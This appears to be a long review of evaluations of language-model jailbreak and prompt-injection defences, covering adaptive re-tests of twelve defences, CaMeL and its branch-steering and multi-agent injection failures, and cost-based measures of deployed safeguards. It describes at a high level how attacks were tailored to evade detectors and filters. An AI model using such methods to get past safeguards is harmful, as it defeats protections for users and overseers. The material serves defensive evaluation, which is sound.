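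Even moderate errors by a judge can make large differences between defences look smaller. Suppose a judge mislabels 20% of harmful replies as harmless and 20% of harmless ones as harmful. If attacks really succeed 10% of the time against one defence and 50% against another, the measured rates will be 26% and 50%. If the judge labels replies by coin flip, both measured rates will be about 50%.

Prompt-injection tests mostly avoid this problem because a program can check what the agent did, so their results are usually more reliable than those of jailbreak tests.

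### Early re-tests of AI agents

In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) attacked eight defences on agents built from two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, rewording of incoming text, and training on failed attacks. The attacker could see the parameters of both the model and the defence. Attacks tailored to each defence had a success rate above 50% on 100 test cases for every combination of agent and defence they tested.

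The defences performed much worse against attacks tailored to them. One defence rejects text that a language model finds improbable, because automatically optimised attack strings often look like gibberish. Strings optimised without regard to this filter succeeded in 24% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 22% on the Llama agent. Strings also optimised to read more naturally succeeded in 76% and 61%. A fine-tuned detector flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the tailored ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

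Most of the defences made the Vicuna agent produce more malformed output, such as endless repetition. This counted as a failed attack, so some of the defences' original success had little to do with security. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how much the defences disrupted normal work. They also attacked each defence alone, so a combination might have done better.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, describes a similar test on a much stronger model. The agent tested was powered by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The test used AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates settings such as an office, a bank and a travel service. The agent carries out a user's request with tools such as email and meets hidden instructions in the material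 it reads.

The strongest attack that came with the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the particular system.

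CAISI also repeated attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. Counting an attack as successful if any attempt worked raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate would have been close to 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance, but the agent resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. A single average also doesn't show how much the tasks differed in harm, which ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

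CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a later public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against each. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A fixed set of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a more resistant model look safer than it is.

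### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Schwinn and colleagues had predicted in February 2025 that few outsiders would re-test language-model defences, because the models cost so much to run. The largest re-test came eight months later, from a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, chose twelve defences in four families:

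- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks which parts of the text are trusted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO adds a passage of text, optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests.
- **Training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filtering.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
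- **Secret knowledge.** Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and rejects the text if the model fails. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls, since the user's request can't have caused them.

The researchers used gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, an automated search and human attackers, choosing the methods that seemed most likely to work against each defence. In reinforcement learning, an attacking model improves through practice against the defence. In the search, a language model revises earlier attempts based on the target's responses. The attacker's access ranged from full knowledge of the model's parameters to only its output. Against the filters, the search also had access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider would rarely have.

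The re-tests used benchmarks like those in the original evaluations. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, two jailbreak defences tested on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They also succeeded in every case tried against StruQ, where the goal was only to make the model print a chosen phrase. Data Sentinel's original paper reported that the defence missed almost no attacks. In the re-test, attacks got past it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

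The other eight defences were tested on 80 cases from AgentDojo. For MetaSecAlign, which is itself a trained model, the search raised the attack success rate from a reported 2% to 96%. The table gives results for the other seven, which were added to two commercial models. The fixed attack comes from AgentDojo, and the second column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

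| Defence | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
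| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly on that model if tested with the fixed attack alone.

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed. Nasr and colleagues suspect that tuning it to raise fewer false alarms might remove its remaining robustness. PIGuard did better in *AutoDojo*, where the attacker could see only whether each attempt had worked, with an attack success rate of 28% on GPT-4o-mini. The models and tasks differ, but the attacker's more limited information probably explains some of the difference in results.

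Nasr and colleagues conclude that agents with the prompting defences were no more robust than undefended agents. Their GPT-5 Mini results don't quite fit this, since Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. The drop is large for 80 cases, although results varied a good deal between runs of the search and each case got only one run. The researchers expect a larger attack budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

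Secrecy can give a defence some protection, as MELON's results show. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and in 95% when it did.

The training defences failed in much the same way as the image classifiers that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that training has to keep generating new attacks.

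Automated attackers can also exploit a faulty grader. In an early version of the StruQ test, the attacking model learned to get high scores by repeating one phrase many times, which worked because language models tend to echo repeated text. These scores were not evidence about the strength of the defence, so the researchers checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### The human contest

More than 500 people attacked agents in AgentDojo in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions after each attempt but did not know which defence, if any, was in place. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

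Nasr and colleagues compared people with the automated search on 29 scenarios that both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them could try each scenario while the search had a single run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The results are therefore better evidence that it helps to have many different attackers than that people are generally better at attacking than software. *Claudini* reported in 2026 that AI agents had since become better at writing attacks, so the comparison may already be out of date.

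Most individual attempts failed. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of attempts succeeded without a defence and 0.4% against MELON. On another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so differences in who took part, or in what they had already learned, probably affect these figures. The figures are so a poor measure of how much each defence slowed attackers down.

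### How far the twelve failures generalise

The twelve results can't be used to rank the defences. Breaking StruQ meant making a model print a phrase, while breaking MetaSecAlign meant making an agent carry out a harmful action, so the 100% attack success rate against StruQ can't be compared with the 96% against MetaSecAlign. Even within AgentDojo, the same defence did much better on one model than on another.

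Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers generous computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much computing power that would take. The search often needed little of it. Against the Gemini agent, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard, counting only the cases where the search succeeded. The search still relied on a strong language model to write the attempts and on detailed feedback from the target, which commercial systems may not give.

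The researchers picked the defences to cover a range of techniques, so the failure of all twelve can't be used to estimate how many published defences would fail. They also left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text. These would have stopped the attack in most of the chosen scenarios, whatever the text contained.

### CaMeL: limiting what a deceived model can do

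CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is the best-known defence of this kind. It doesn't try to recognise attacks. It assumes that malicious text may fool a language model and limits what can happen next. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. It never sees the emails, web pages or other data that the program will handle.
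- A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, such as a name or a summary. It has no tools.
- An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against security policies before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and send him the time of a meeting. The privileged model writes three steps: read the chat, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An attacker who has posted in the chat can't add a fourth step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the chat. The attacker might still trick the quarantined model into returning a different address. A policy against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would stop the message from going there, but it would also block the task when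 there is no attack, since Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

The guarantee is called control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining the agent's tool calls to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Like a certificate for an image classifier, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the user can be trusted, so CaMeL does not protect against jailbreaks. It also does not ensure that a summary of a malicious document is true.

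An attacker can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the plan has the agent do one thing when a page shows a certain button and another when it doesn't, a fake button can make the agent take the wrong branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. The attacker can't add a new action to the plan, but a plan with many branches may already contain a dangerous one.

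The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. Hidden instructions in the database made the third agent email private data to an outsider. The researchers proved that such systems generally lack control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data and agents may include results in their requests.

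Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that the privileged models can't read. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with five models and 949 attacked cases per model. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These attacks were not tailored to the defence, and one of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all of them without any defence. The argument from multi-CaMeL's design is stronger evidence than these results. That argument depends on the interpreter having no bugs, so an outside attempt to break the software would still be useful. It would also add independence, because several of the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second* had helped to create CaMeL.

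CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on the original AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop on 112 multi-step professional tasks for teams of agents. Giving each agent its own copy of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two. The loss may therefore shrink as models improve, though five models are too few to be sure.

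Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code for data it can't see. The agents worked reasonably well only after the researchers added a full description of every tool's output format. A model that programs better should have less trouble with this, but it would still struggle with requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the plan can't be written without reading the email. These requests are the hardest to handle with CaMeL, and they are also where agents are most vulnerable. In *AutoDojo*'s tests of existing defences, attacks succeeded much more often on them than on requests that named the action.

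## Measurements of deployed language-model safeguards

CaMeL's guarantee does not cover jailbreaks, and companies that offer a model to the public have no comparable guarantee against jailbreaks. They usually rely on refusal training and on filters for inputs and outputs. Outside testers often don't know which safeguards are in place, and the company can change them at any time. Many testers therefore measure how much expert time, money, computation or repetition it takes to beat a safeguard, rather than only whether someone can.

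### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures the effort needed to break safeguards in hours of expert work. With AI companies' cooperation, staff at the institute, a government body, pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. The staff found one in every system they tested.

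The headline comparison is between two leading models released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the same work, Davies (2025) gives two more comparisons:

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
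| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The first row shows a 40-fold difference, but the two figures measure different kinds of work. The expert used an already public attack against the earlier model, while the later model required a new one. Two models are also too few to show a trend, and the second row shows that little of the progress may extend to requests outside biology.

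The institute attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. In a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric". The time depends on who the expert is and what tools the team has already built, and Davies says the team's attacks grow more sophisticated each time defenders make progress. An attack that took seven hours in 2025 might take the same team two hours a year later, with no change in the model. The institute expects a novice to need far longer, but expert time doesn't measure how much longer, or show whether a novice could use the answers. The two models in the headline comparison are anonymous, so a customer can't use the result to choose between products.

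### Money

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in California, names the models it tests and gives a price for breaking them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started from 67 attack techniques, most adapted from public sources. They randomly sampled 1,000 of the hundreds of millions of possible combinations, and an experienced attacker on the team put together another 500. The tests used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

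Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight requests per domain. Only combinations that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more and then on all 72. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
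|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The costs in the table are for random search only, so they probably overstate what a skilled attacker would pay to break the two weaker models.

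The last column also mixes two calculations. The $58 and $278 are averages, found by dividing what the random search cost by the number of universal jailbreaks it produced. That doesn't work for a model with none. For those, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and confirms the rest on 103 requests in total. A sample of 103 is large enough to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. The attacker stops at the first combination that passes. The expected cost is

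$$\text{cost} = c\,\left[\,8 + s\,(103-8)\,\right]\times\frac{V}{W}\times r$$

Here c is the average cost of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that survive the first eight requests, V is the number of combinations tested, and W is the number expected to pass both stages. The factor r raises the cost when the successes are near-copies, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

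In a hypothetical case where an attempt costs 5 cents and a tenth of the combinations pass the first stage, testing one combination costs 17.5 × $0.05, or about 88 cents. If 20 in 1,000 pass both stages, the attacker needs to try 50 on average, which costs about $44. If r is 2, the estimate rises to about $88.

When no combination passes, W is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. In that case, Timm and colleagues set W to 3. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. At that rate an attacker would need about 333 combinations on average, which gives the $14,200 bound on the *average* cost. An attacker facing the same rate would still have about a one-in-four chance of success within the first 100 combinations.

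The bound also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would have doubled. It is $14,200 in every domain where the search failed, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show which of two unbroken safeguards is stronger.

Applying the second calculation to all four models gives a fairer comparison. Attacking Grok 4.5 then costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581, excluding biology. If the attacker skips the cheap first stage, these ranges rise to $719–$954 and $1,900–$6,200, while the bound for the other two models stays at $14,200. The models rank in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the size of the gap varies.

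Results for individual domains are less stable than the overall ranking. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards on cyber requests at $24 and calls cyber its weakest domain. In the second calculation, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where its safeguards were broken. The correction for near-copies may explain the reversal.

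The automatic grader also undercounts successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues checked it against 600 answers that people had labelled. It wrongly counted only 2.3% of harmless answers as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real ones. At that error rate, a jailbreak that works on 90% of requests would have a measured success rate of about 69%, too low to count as universal. On biological requests the grader missed a third of successes, so a jailbreak that always works would measure about 67%. This may partly explain why the search found no universal biological jailbreak for the two weaker models, but it can't fully explain it, since an earlier Grok model had ten.

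The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably aren't due to the grader missing successful attacks. People checked 100 random answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes.

The test's larger gap is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that change in response to the model's replies. They say these attacks work best against the most robust models but cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is not the hardest possible test.

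FAR.AI built it for a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, and it suits that purpose. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of these attacks should reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model can meet the standard and still be insecure, but if it fails, its developer has not matched defences that competitors already run, such as filters that check the model's reasoning or internal signals as well as its text.

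FAR.AI had earlier helped OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, test and improve GPT-5's safeguards, according to its own *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The published method makes any favouritism easier to detect, though FAR.AI gives the unredacted attacks only to approved readers.

The July results do not cover OpenAI's and Google's newer models, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. A newer model may not rank where its predecessor did. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of universal biological jailbreaks the expert found fell from ten to none, while the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

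### Computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it uses rather than by its price, which changes whenever a company changes its fees. This follows the practice in cryptography of rating a system by the work needed to break it. Running a model once takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens, the word fragments that it processes. An eight-billion-parameter model writing 250 tokens therefore uses about 4 trillion operations. The total also includes the operations used by any second model that writes or grades the attacks.

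For each number of queries λ, they record the share of harmful requests that the attack has broken so far, R(λ), and the average computation spent on each request, C(λ). Their main measure is the computation at which the attack first breaks half of the requests:

$$C_{0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\left\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\right\}$$

The table gives this figure, in trillions of operations, for three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open eight-billion-parameter model. "Not reached" means ten queries weren't enough.

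| Training stage | Gradient-based attack | Repeated rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 |
| Then preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Then reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |

Every attack needed less computation to break the final model than to break either of the other two. On the final model, fixed templates needed about a twentieth of the computation of the gradient-based attack, so an evaluator who tested only the gradient-based attack would have badly overestimated how much computation an attacker needs.

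Models with similar attack success rates can differ in how much computation it takes to break them. Fixed templates broke 99% of requests on a model with half a billion parameters and 94% on a seven-billion-parameter version, but reaching a 50% success rate took nearly three times as much computation on the larger one. Part of that increase comes from the extra computation needed to run a larger model, and doesn't show that it resists attacks better.

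A safety-trained version of another small model, Qwen3-4B, gave mixed results. Template and rewriting attacks took more computation to succeed on half the requests than on the original model. But the gradient-based attack, which never succeeded on half the requests on the original, did so on the safety-trained version at 189 trillion operations.

Ehghaghi and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, tested only small open models. Outsiders can't calculate their measure directly for a commercial model whose size is secret, and attackers using such a model pay the company's price rather than the cost of the computation. The measure also leaves out human labour and the risk that the company closes the attacker's account. It is better suited to comparing training methods than to rating products.

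### Chance per attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often one attempt succeeds. Its tests use private sets of jailbreaks, so developers can't train on them, and Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests. These are the scores for three models it tested in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
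| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Attempts about chemical weapons are about four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra, while attempts about biological weapons are only about twice as likely to succeed. A success here means one harmful exchange, not necessarily a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts. They are also poor predictors of whether an attacker who keeps trying will succeed, as CAISI's repeated attacks showed.

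In Gray Swan's latest contest, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attack attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. The success rate by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the models, more than 600 would have succeeded even against GPT-6.1 Terra.

Only 1,179 of the participants broke any model. The average rate therefore combines many people who never succeeded with a minority who succeeded about 133 times each, and it would change with different participants. A company worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the results of the best hundred participants than from the average.

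Gray Swan sells security for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its tracker also includes prompt-injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled Cygnet, the name of Gray Swan's own product line. Outsiders can't check the test items because they are private.

Some benchmarks report how much an attack worsens a model's behaviour. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a "Resilience Gap", the share of acceptable answers without an attack minus the share with one, and warns that the gap is meaningful only alongside the starting level. If one model falls from 99% to 90% and another from 70% to 65%, the second has the smaller gap (5 points against 9) but gives unacceptable answers three and a half times as often under attack.

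### The cost to ordinary users

None of the measures so far penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. Anthropic's papers on its Constitutional Classifiers are unusual in reporting a safeguard's drawbacks as well as what it blocks. The classifiers are separate models that check the language model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

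For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first had outsiders attack a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, an improved version cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public for a week. Four of 339 participants passed all eight levels, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak.

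The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, runs a check that needs little computation on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. They report a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with a version that ran the more demanding classifier on every exchange, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's.

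These are a developer's tests of its own product, although the UK institute also attacked the classifiers and worked with Anthropic to fix the weaknesses it found. FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 is independent evidence that Anthropic's safeguards now stop common attacks, but it can't show how much the classifiers contribute.

A system with a low average refusal rate can also refuse a few users often. If one request in 50 concerned biology or chemistry, and all of the 2025 system's extra refusals fell on those requests, it would refuse 19% of them. Claude Fable 5, which hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, seems to show a similar pattern. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it handed over roughly 8% of tasks, most of them science questions, in tests of general ability by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Test questions are harder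 and more scientific than everyday requests, so 8% is not an estimate of what most people experience.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index, launched on 1 December, that combines five sets of tests into one score covering both answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. For each type of harm, it compares how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subject, and gives the first rate more weight.

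Anyone choosing a model needs separate rates for harmful requests refused and harmless ones answered, because a single combined score can't show which error the model makes. If refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers, a model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 75% of harmless ones would score 91, and so would one that refused 90% and answered 93%. The second model would let through ten times as many harmful requests but turn away fewer than a third as many harmless ones.

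The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids arguments about what a model should refuse but leaves out many hard cases. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their makers' own services, but runs open models itself without added safety filters. The comparison therefore favours commercial models, since a careful company can add filters when it deploys an open model. Nvidia and Microsoft, which also develop models, helped to write the list of risks behind the index, and Gray Swan is among its supporters.

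### 620 harmful answers and no universal jailbreak

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 620 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5, the model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. Franco heads the security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops the attack software used in the study. The software used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including insults, fraud and malware.

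| Attack on Claude Fable 5 | Attempts | Confirmed harmful answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search that adapts to replies | 7,826 | 393 | 5.02% |
| Repeated rewriting that adapts to replies | 3,766 | 177 | 4.70% |
| One persuasive rewording | 7,826 | 33 | 0.42% |
| Fixed disguises | 46,956 | 17 | 0.04% |

Adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out, produced 570 of the 620 answers. The fixed disguises, which are closest to FAR.AI's method, almost never worked in Franco's study either.

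The two studies also count different things. A jailbreak that worked on 5% of requests would add hundreds of harmful answers to Franco's count but fall far below FAR.AI's threshold of 75%. Their subjects only partly overlap. Cybersecurity accounted for six of the 620 answers, while Claude Fable 5 did much worse on misinformation, which FAR.AI did not test. Franco counts each answer once, however dangerous it is. But Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks.

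The model's safeguards may also have changed between the studies. The first version of Franco's study dates from June. Anthropic restored worldwide access to the model on 1 July after the US government lifted restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, and FAR.AI tested the model in mid-July. But the differences in attacks, thresholds and subjects are enough on their own to explain why the results differ.

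Franco's count depends heavily on the graders. An answer counted as harmful if at least four of five language models from different companies judged it harmful. The strictest grader confirmed harm in 20% of the answers it checked, and the most lenient in 66.5%. For the two attacks used on every model in the study, the success rate against Claude Fable 5 was 4.45% if one vote was enough, 2.72% if four were needed and 0.82% if all five were. The June version relied on a majority of three graders, one of which had confirmed harm in nearly every answer it checked.

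Claude Fable 5 answered only 56.1% of attempts on the same two attacks, compared with 91.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Among the attempts each model answered, the branching search succeeded at almost the same rate on both, 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that much of the newer model's advantage against this attack comes from its readiness to refuse. An empty reply gives an attacker nothing, so the lower overall success rate still measures real protection. The model may also refuse harmless requests, which the study didn't include.

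A later round added the next release, Claude Fable 5.1, and found it less robust than both older models. The two shared attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time on Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% on Claude Fable 5 and 5.76% on Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the change from Claude Fable 5 came from the single persuasive rewording, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, though Claude Fable 5.1 did better on some requests involving children. Franco used a newer attacking model in that round, which may have inflated the increase, and has not yet checked this by running the same attacking model against Claude Fable 5.

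## How to judge a defence that stops only some attacks

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but Franco's software got 620 harmful answers from it. More testing would not settle whether such safeguards are good enough, because people also disagree about what a defence is worth once someone has beaten it.

### The security view and the risk-reduction view

Security researchers traditionally consider a defence broken if an attacker who knows how it works can beat it with ordinary resources. Cryptographers consider every attacker whose computing power stays within some limit, which they set far above what anyone can obtain. A machine that made a billion billion guesses a second would need more than ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. Lengthening the key by one bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender.

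Nasr and colleagues hold language-model defences to a similar standard. They accept a defence that enough computation could break, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology. A defence that a cluster of ordinary AI chips can beat in 24 hours does not qualify. One reason to be this strict is that a test with a weak attacker measures the attacker's limits instead of the defence's strength. Another is that a specialist may need a month to find an attack, but once someone has turned it into software, anyone can run it in minutes.

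On the risk-reduction view, a safeguard can be worth having even if a skilled attacker can beat it, just as a door lock prevents burglaries although a locksmith can open it. It may make an attack take more effort than it is worth, delay the attacker, or raise the chance of detection. Anthropic takes this view in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to make them require a lot of effort and to find the serious ones before attackers do. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a standard that an imperfect safeguard can meet, but the strict standard would not help a customer choose between the systems that the UK AI Security Institute tested. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every one, so they would all fail.

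Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that researchers should start from what real attackers want and can do. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than computing a faint pattern to put on it. An attacker who can choose the input can look for an ordinary picture that the classifier already gets wrong, and a defence that resists tiny changes but makes more ordinary mistakes would help that attacker. Real attackers are often less sophisticated than the ones in research papers but also less restricted, so the argument can justify judging a partial defence more harshly as well as more leniently.

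Much of the disagreement depends on whether each attacker must pay the full cost of an attack. If a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find and a thousand people use it, the cost is $14.20 each. The strict standard suits cases where attackers can share what they find, where they can practise unobserved on their own copy of a model, or where a single success could do irreversible damage. A defence that raises the cost of attacks is more useful against spam or petty fraud, where each success earns little and the company can close accounts and repair its filters.

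A public chatbot faces both situations, because the same safeguards must handle requests for an insulting poem and requests for help with a weapon. A company can reasonably apply the strict standard only to the weapon requests. Under either standard, though, testing with fixed attacks is not enough.

### Six criteria for a real improvement

A developer who claims that an imperfect defence is still an improvement should have evidence on six points.

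| Criterion | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Gain under adaptive attack | Give an attacker who knows the defence equal time and tools against the system with and without it | The gain appears only against fixed attacks |
| No hidden loss on other attacks | Compare the new system with the one it replaces, one attack type at a time | A higher average hides a large drop on one type |
| Cost to harmless use | Send harmless requests through the whole system, including some close to forbidden subjects | Most refusals fall on one group of users |
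| Attacker's cost against the value of success | Price the cheapest known attack, allowing for copying, and compare it with what a success is worth | An attack costs less than it earns |
| Severity of what gets through | Ask experts what the output adds to what the attacker could get elsewhere | Attacks rarely succeed, but the successes are dangerous |
| Speed of repair | Measure the time from an attack's first use to a working fix, then repeat the earlier tests | The fix reopens an old weakness or blocks many more harmless requests |

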